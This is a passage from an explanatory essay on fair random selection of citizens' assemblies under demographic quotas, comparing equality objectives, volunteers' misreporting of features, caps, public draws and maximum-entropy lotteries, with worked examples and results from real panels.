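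Stefánsson also suggests that the value of a chance may start to rise faster near certainty, so that going from 99% to 100% matters more than going from 59% to 60%. If so, a rescuer should accept a smaller risk of saving one person instead of 99. A logarithm cannot represent this, because it assigns less value to the last percentage point than to any before it.

Justifying the logarithm therefore requires a further premise. Either Moulin's requirement that the ranking should not depend on each person's units or the requirement that separate groups get probability in proportion to their size would be enough. Under the second requirement, Segal's boat goes out for a single person half the time.

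## Choosing citizens' panels under quotas

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen people who hear from experts, discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Recommendations from two assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Volunteers usually have equal claims to a seat, and no lives depend on who is chosen, so every weight can be 1, but quotas make the selection difficult.

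Organisers start by inviting a large random sample of the population. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that typically only 2% to 5% of those invited agree to take part, and some groups agree more often than others. Graduates, for example, tend to be overrepresented. Organisers therefore set quotas on features such as age, gender and education. A panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women. The organisers then look for a lottery over panels that meet all the quotas, giving volunteers chances of selection that are as equal as the quotas allow.

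### Quotas on one feature

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a climate panel with ten seats. A fifth of the population is less concerned about climate change than the rest, so the organisers reserve two seats for less concerned people and eight for more concerned people. They invite 1,000 households and get 100 volunteers, of whom only four are less concerned. Each of those four has a 50% chance of getting one of the two seats reserved for them, while each of the other 96 has an 8.3% chance of getting one of the remaining eight.

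The organisers' choice of equality measure makes no difference here. The quotas fix the sum of the chances in each group, and dividing that sum equally within the group gives the largest product, the highest minimum and the lowest maximum. Each person's chance is then their group's seats divided by its volunteers. Minimising the highest chance would also allow unequal chances among the 96, but organisers can treat people with the same features alike.

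These chances are very unequal among the volunteers, but before anyone replied, everyone invited had the same chance of ending up on the panel. About 200 of the 1,000 invitations would have gone to less concerned households, and 2% of those produced a volunteer, compared with 12% of the other 800. The chance was therefore 2% × 50% = 1% for the less concerned households and 12% × 8.3% = 1% for the others.

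The weighted product can give the same result without quotas. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues make each volunteer's chance proportional to 1/q_i, where q_i is the probability that the person volunteers if invited. This is the formula k w_i/W from the second section, with 1/q_i as the weight. In the climate example, the weights are 50 and 8.3, the total weight is 1,000, and the chances are again 50% and 8.3%. Nobody can observe q_i directly, so Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues estimate it by comparing the volunteers with people in a general survey. Quotas need only population figures, but they leave a reluctant member of a group with a lower chance than an eager one.

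### Features that overlap

Most panels have quotas on several features, so each volunteer belongs to several groups. Suppose a panel of four must include two younger and two older people, and also two people from the city and two from the country. There are 30 volunteers: ten younger people from the city, ten older people from the country, nine younger people from the country, and Vera, the only older person from the city.

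A panel that includes any of the nine younger country people has room for only one of them, and must also include Vera to balance the quotas. If Vera's chance is q, each of the nine has a chance of q/9 and each of the other 20 volunteers has a chance of (2 − q)/10, so the organisers only have to choose q.

| Objective | Vera | Each of the nine | Each of the other 20 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
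| Leximin | 95% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| Largest product | 67% | 7.4% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Goldilocks | 40% | 4.4% | 16.0% | 11.2% |
| Minimax | 18% | 2.0% | 18.2% | 9.4% |

Leximin raises q until the nine have the same chance as the other 20. *Minimax* makes the highest chance as low as possible, so it reduces q until Vera's chance is no higher than that of the 20. The logarithm of the product is 10 log q + 20 log(2 − q) plus a constant. It is largest when 10/q = 20/(2 − q), which gives q = 2/3.

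*Goldilocks*, which Baharav and Flanigan designed to avoid both very low and very high chances, minimises

max(p) / (k/n) + γ × (k/n) / min(p)

Here max(p) and min(p) are the highest and lowest chances, k/n is the average chance, and γ sets how much low chances matter relative to high ones. Baharav and Flanigan mainly use γ = 1. The formula for the 30 volunteers is then 7.5q + 1.2/q, which is smallest when q is 0.4. At that value, Vera's chance is three times the average, and each of the nine has a third of the average.

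If some lottery keeps every chance within a factor of d of the average, Goldilocks keeps every chance within a factor of 2d. The first lottery's Goldilocks score is at most 2d, so the lowest possible score is too, and neither term can exceed the score.

Simple water-filling doesn't maximise the product here. If everyone's chance rises together, the younger people and the country people reach their limits at 10.5%, and Vera's chance then rises alone to 95%. This fills all four seats and gives the same chances as leximin. The quotas overlap in a way that breaks the submodularity condition under which water-filling also maximises the product. Compared with leximin, maximising the product gives 20 people an extra 2.8 percentage points each, while the nine lose 3.1 points each and Vera loses 28. Leximin rules out such an exchange however many people gain from it.

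### Searching for the best lottery

Even this small example has 2,925 valid panels, and a real one has far too many to list. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, solve the problem with *column generation*, which builds up a short list of useful panels. To maximise the product, we can treat the task as a Nash lottery in which the options are panels and each volunteer likes the panels that include them. By the test for Nash lotteries, the product is at its largest exactly when every valid panel P satisfies

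Σ 1/p_i ≤ n, summed over the members of P

The search then works as follows:

1. Start with a few valid panels that include every volunteer between them.
2. Find the lottery over these panels that maximises the product.
3. Give each volunteer a score of 1/p_i, and find the valid panel whose members have the highest total score.
4. If that total is no more than n, stop. Otherwise, add the panel to the list and go back to step 2.

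At the best chances for Vera's panel, a panel without her scores 4/0.133 = 30. A panel that includes her also scores 30, made up of 1.5 for Vera, 13.5 for one of the nine and 7.5 for each of the other two members. At leximin's chances, panels without Vera score 38, so the search would give them more probability.

The other objectives need different scores, but the procedure is the same. Step 3 uses integer linear programming, a standard method for problems with yes-or-no choices. Finding even one valid panel is NP-hard in general, but real cases are usually manageable. Baharav and Flanigan maximised the product on a laptop in 29 seconds for 239 volunteers and in 14 minutes for 1,727. The final lottery needs no more panels than there are volunteers.

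Average fair share gives everyone who fits on a valid panel a chance of at least 1/n, but on a panel of 30 that is only a thirtieth of the average chance.

### Nine real panels

Many organisers used to fill panels one person at a time, choosing at random from whichever group most urgently needed members. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues tested such a procedure on data from ten assemblies, and in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Under leximin, the lowest chance any volunteer had was between 26% and 65% of the average. In the typical assembly, the older procedure gave nearly half the volunteers a lower chance than leximin gave anyone. Several organisations have since adopted leximin. The Sortition Foundation in the UK had used it for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

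Baharav and Flanigan compared the four objectives on nine datasets. In the table below, the percentage is the lowest chance as a share of the highest minimum any lottery could achieve. The multiple is the highest chance divided by the lowest maximum any lottery could achieve. A perfect result would be 100% and 1.00×.

| Volunteers | Places | Leximin | Largest product | Goldilocks | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
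| 239 | 30 | 100%, 2.00× | 62%, 2.00× | 72%, 1.10× | 0%, 1.00× |
| 312 | 35 | 100%, 1.33× | 67%, 1.33× | 90%, 1.00× | 0%, 1.00× |
| 161 | 44 | 100%, 1.00× | 61%, 1.00× | 100%, 1.00× | 0%, 1.00× |
| 250 | 20 | 100%, 1.00× | 61%, 1.00× | 100%, 1.00× | 0%, 1.00× |
| 404 | 40 | 100%, 1.17× | 57%, 1.17× | 95%, 1.00× | 0%, 1.00× |
| 70 | 24 | 100%, 1.11× | 90%, 1.08× | 100%, 1.09× | 25%, 1.00× |
| 321 | 30 | 100%, 3.50× | 46%, 3.50× | 70%, 1.38× | 0%, 1.00× |
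| 1,727 | 110 | 98%, 1.00× | 78%, 1.00× | 100%, 1.00× | 0%, 1.00× |
| 825 | 75 | 100%, 1.00× | 45%, 1.00× | 100%, 1.00× | 0%, 1.00× |

Leximin's 98% is due to numerical error. In the datasets with 161, 250, 1,727 and 825 volunteers, the quotas force at least one volunteer to have a chance of selection of 1, so the highest chance is 1 under all four objectives.

The product performs poorly here. Its highest chance matches leximin's in every dataset except the one with 70 volunteers, and its lowest chance is always worse. Goldilocks comes within 10% of the best possible figure on both measures in seven of the nine datasets.

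But the comparison covers only the two extremes, and the product's advantage over leximin in Vera's panel went to the people in between. That advantage may be small in practice. Leximin's geometric mean in Vera's panel is only 4% below the maximum. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports tests on 47 real panels, in which the geometric mean averaged 12.9% for both leximin and Goldilocks, compared with 9.6% for the older procedure. An organiser who mainly wants nobody to have too little or too much chance has good reason to prefer Goldilocks to the product.

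### Pretending to have a rare feature

In the climate example, a more concerned volunteer could claim to be less concerned. Five people would then compete for the two reserved seats, and the liar's chance would rise from 8.3% to 40%. No choice of objective can prevent this, because the quotas alone determine the chances. Nobody can check an opinion, and volunteers can easily guess that people who worry less about the climate rarely sign up.

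When features overlap, the objective affects how much a volunteer can gain by lying. Suppose Vera is really a younger person from the country, like the nine. If she told the truth, there would be no older city people, so none of these ten volunteers could be on a valid panel. Her lie raises her chance from zero to 67% under the product, 95% under leximin, 40% under Goldilocks and 18% under minimax.

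Enlarging the pool doesn't reduce Vera's chance if the organisers maximise the product. Suppose there are 3,000 volunteers for the same four seats: 1,000 younger people from the city, 1,000 older people from the country, 999 younger people from the country, and Vera. Her chance is still 67% under the product and is 99.9% under leximin, but it falls to 4.2% under Goldilocks and 0.2% under minimax. Doubling Vera's chance also doubles the chances of the 999 younger people from the country, which adds 1,000 log 2 to the sum of logarithms. Raising her chance lowers the product only through the small losses to the 2,000 others. With ten seats and the same even quotas, the product would make Vera certain of a place.

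Flanigan, Liang and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, however large the pool, a single lie can sometimes raise a person's chance from 0 to 1 under both the product and leximin. Their proof assumes that the quotas only have to hold on average. They also tested both objectives on eight real datasets, copying the volunteers to simulate larger pools. Both remained highly vulnerable to lying as the pools grew, even when a person lied about only one feature. A volunteer could gain just by claiming the most underrepresented value of every feature, which they might guess from census figures and the make-up of past pools.

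Baharav and Flanigan prove that under Goldilocks, a group of c liars can raise one member's chance by at most on the order of √c/n. This requires that every honest volunteer fits on some valid panel and that every combination of features in the pool makes up a reasonable share of it. (Vera's example doesn't meet the first condition.) Under the product and leximin, the gain can be of order c/n. If a fixed fraction of the volunteers lie, c/n stays the same as the pool grows, while √c/n shrinks.

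This result allows for liars who know everyone's features and coordinate perfectly. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who lie usually seem to act alone and tend to claim marginalised identities that are hard to check. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues suggest dropping quotas on the features that most affect who volunteers, which reduces the reward for lying but gives up some control over who is on the panel.

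### What a cap on chances can repair

An organiser could still maximise the product but cap each volunteer's chance. With 30 volunteers and a cap of 40%, this gives exactly the Goldilocks chances in the table for Vera's panel. With 3,000 volunteers, a cap of three times the average would limit Vera's chance to 0.4%, so she would gain very little by lying.

The cap also affects honest people whose chances depend on hers. In the larger pool, the 999 younger country people would share that 0.4%, leaving each with about 1/333 of the average chance. Vera would face the same cap if she were telling the truth.

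A cap also cannot go below what the quotas require. The four less concerned volunteers for the climate panel must have an average chance of 50%, so any feasible cap must be at least 50%, which would still allow a liar to reach 40%. In four of the nine real datasets, no cap below 100% is possible.

Caps don't protect a group's seats either. Suppose 16 of the more concerned volunteers pretend to be less concerned. Now 20 people are eligible for the two seats reserved for the less concerned, and 80 for the other eight. Each of the 100 volunteers has exactly a 10% chance, so no measure of equality would reveal a problem, but the liars would take 1.6 of the two reserved seats on average.

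A very tight cap on the highest chance can also leave some volunteers with almost no chance. Baharav and Flanigan made the highest chance as low as possible, then raised the lowest chance as far as that cap allowed. In the datasets with 239 and 312 volunteers, the lowest chance was still less than 1% of leximin's. No other objective, including the product, could raise it further under the same cap. Goldilocks exceeded the cap by 10% in the first dataset and by less than 1% in the second, which allowed its lowest chance to reach 72% and 90% of leximin's. An organiser who sets a cap should therefore find the lowest feasible one first and then set the cap slightly above it.

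### Drawing the panel in public

If a computer drew the panel directly from the best lottery, volunteers would have to trust the computer. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues helped the organisers turn leximin's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, some possibly repeated, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines drew the three digits live. Each volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels included them, and therefore their chance of being chosen, which was 8% for someone on 80 panels.

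The original probabilities are rarely exact multiples of 1/1,000, so making the list changes people's chances. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia proved in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* that organisers can always make a list of m panels of k people that changes nobody's chance by more than k/m. For 30 seats and 1,000 panels, the limit is three percentage points, which would matter a lot to someone with a 5% chance.

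In practice, the changes are much smaller. Baharav and Flanigan used *pipage rounding*, which randomly rounds the number of copies of each panel up or down while keeping each person's overall chance the same. They made 1,000 lists for each of their nine datasets, and the lowest and highest chances barely changed from those of the Goldilocks lottery.

Rounding the lottery with the largest product should also lose very little, because small departures from the maximum have little effect as long as the list uses only panels from that lottery. Suppose the lottery uses 200 panels, and each volunteer is on 20 of them and has a 10% chance of selection. Matching that chance exactly would put each volunteer on 100 of the 1,000 listed panels, and independent rounding would typically change this by about two. An error of 2% in each person's chance lowers the geometric mean by about 0.02%. The main danger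 is that someone with a chance below 0.1% might not appear on the list, which would make the product zero. The organisers can check for this before the draw and use a longer list if anyone is missing.

### The most random lottery

As with the four patients, many different lotteries can produce the same chances. Column generation ends with a lottery over few panels, so some volunteers may always serve together and others never do. De Azevedo and Gölz's method, from April 2026, instead finds the most random (highest-entropy) lottery for any chances the organisers prescribe. It extends conditional Poisson sampling to panels with quotas.

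In this lottery, each valid panel's probability is proportional to the product of its members' *multipliers*, positive numbers μ_i that the method has to find:

1. Start with the same multiplier for everyone.
2. Draw many valid panels using the current multipliers.
3. Raise the multipliers of volunteers who appear less often than they should, and lower those of volunteers who appear too often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chances are close enough to the prescribed ones.

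To draw a panel, the computer goes through the volunteers one at a time. For each person, it counts the ways to complete the panel with and without them, weighting each way by the multipliers. It then includes the person with probability equal to the share of the weighted total that includes them. When there are too many quotas to track at once, it checks some only at the end and starts again if the panel breaks one.

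De Azevedo and Gölz tested the method with leximin's and Goldilocks's chances, though organisers could just as well use the chances that maximise the product. On average, the panels had about 10% more distinct combinations of features than those from column generation. The researchers also removed the quotas on one feature at a time and checked how often panels still met them. For many features, none of the panels from column generation met the removed quotas, while panels from the more random lotteries met them more often. The method's main drawback is its computing time. Of 86 real cases, it handled 48 with leximin's chances and 43 with Goldilocks's, and in some of these it completed only a few rounds of adjustment in the time available.

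Organisers can also make every valid panel equally likely instead of prescribing each person's chance. This is easy to explain because it is equivalent to drawing names at random and starting again until the panel meets the quotas. In Vera's example, 900 of the 2,925 valid panels of four include her, so she has a 31% chance and each of the nine has 3.4%. Across 47 real cases, the lowest chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under leximin, and the geometric mean averaged 12.2%, compared with 12.9%. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that this uniform lottery resists misreporting as well as any rule can in large pools, under conditions like those Flanigan, Liang and colleagues used for minimax.

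A highly random lottery is harder to turn into a public draw, because it spreads its probability over too many panels to round. The organisers can instead draw panels from it independently to make a list, then pick one from the list in public. This is exactly as random as drawing a single panel from the lottery. But the chances that volunteers can check on the list match the intended chances less accurately. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, de Azevedo and Gölz can guarantee only that, with 99% confidence, every volunteer's chance on the list is within 2.5 percentage points of the intended one.
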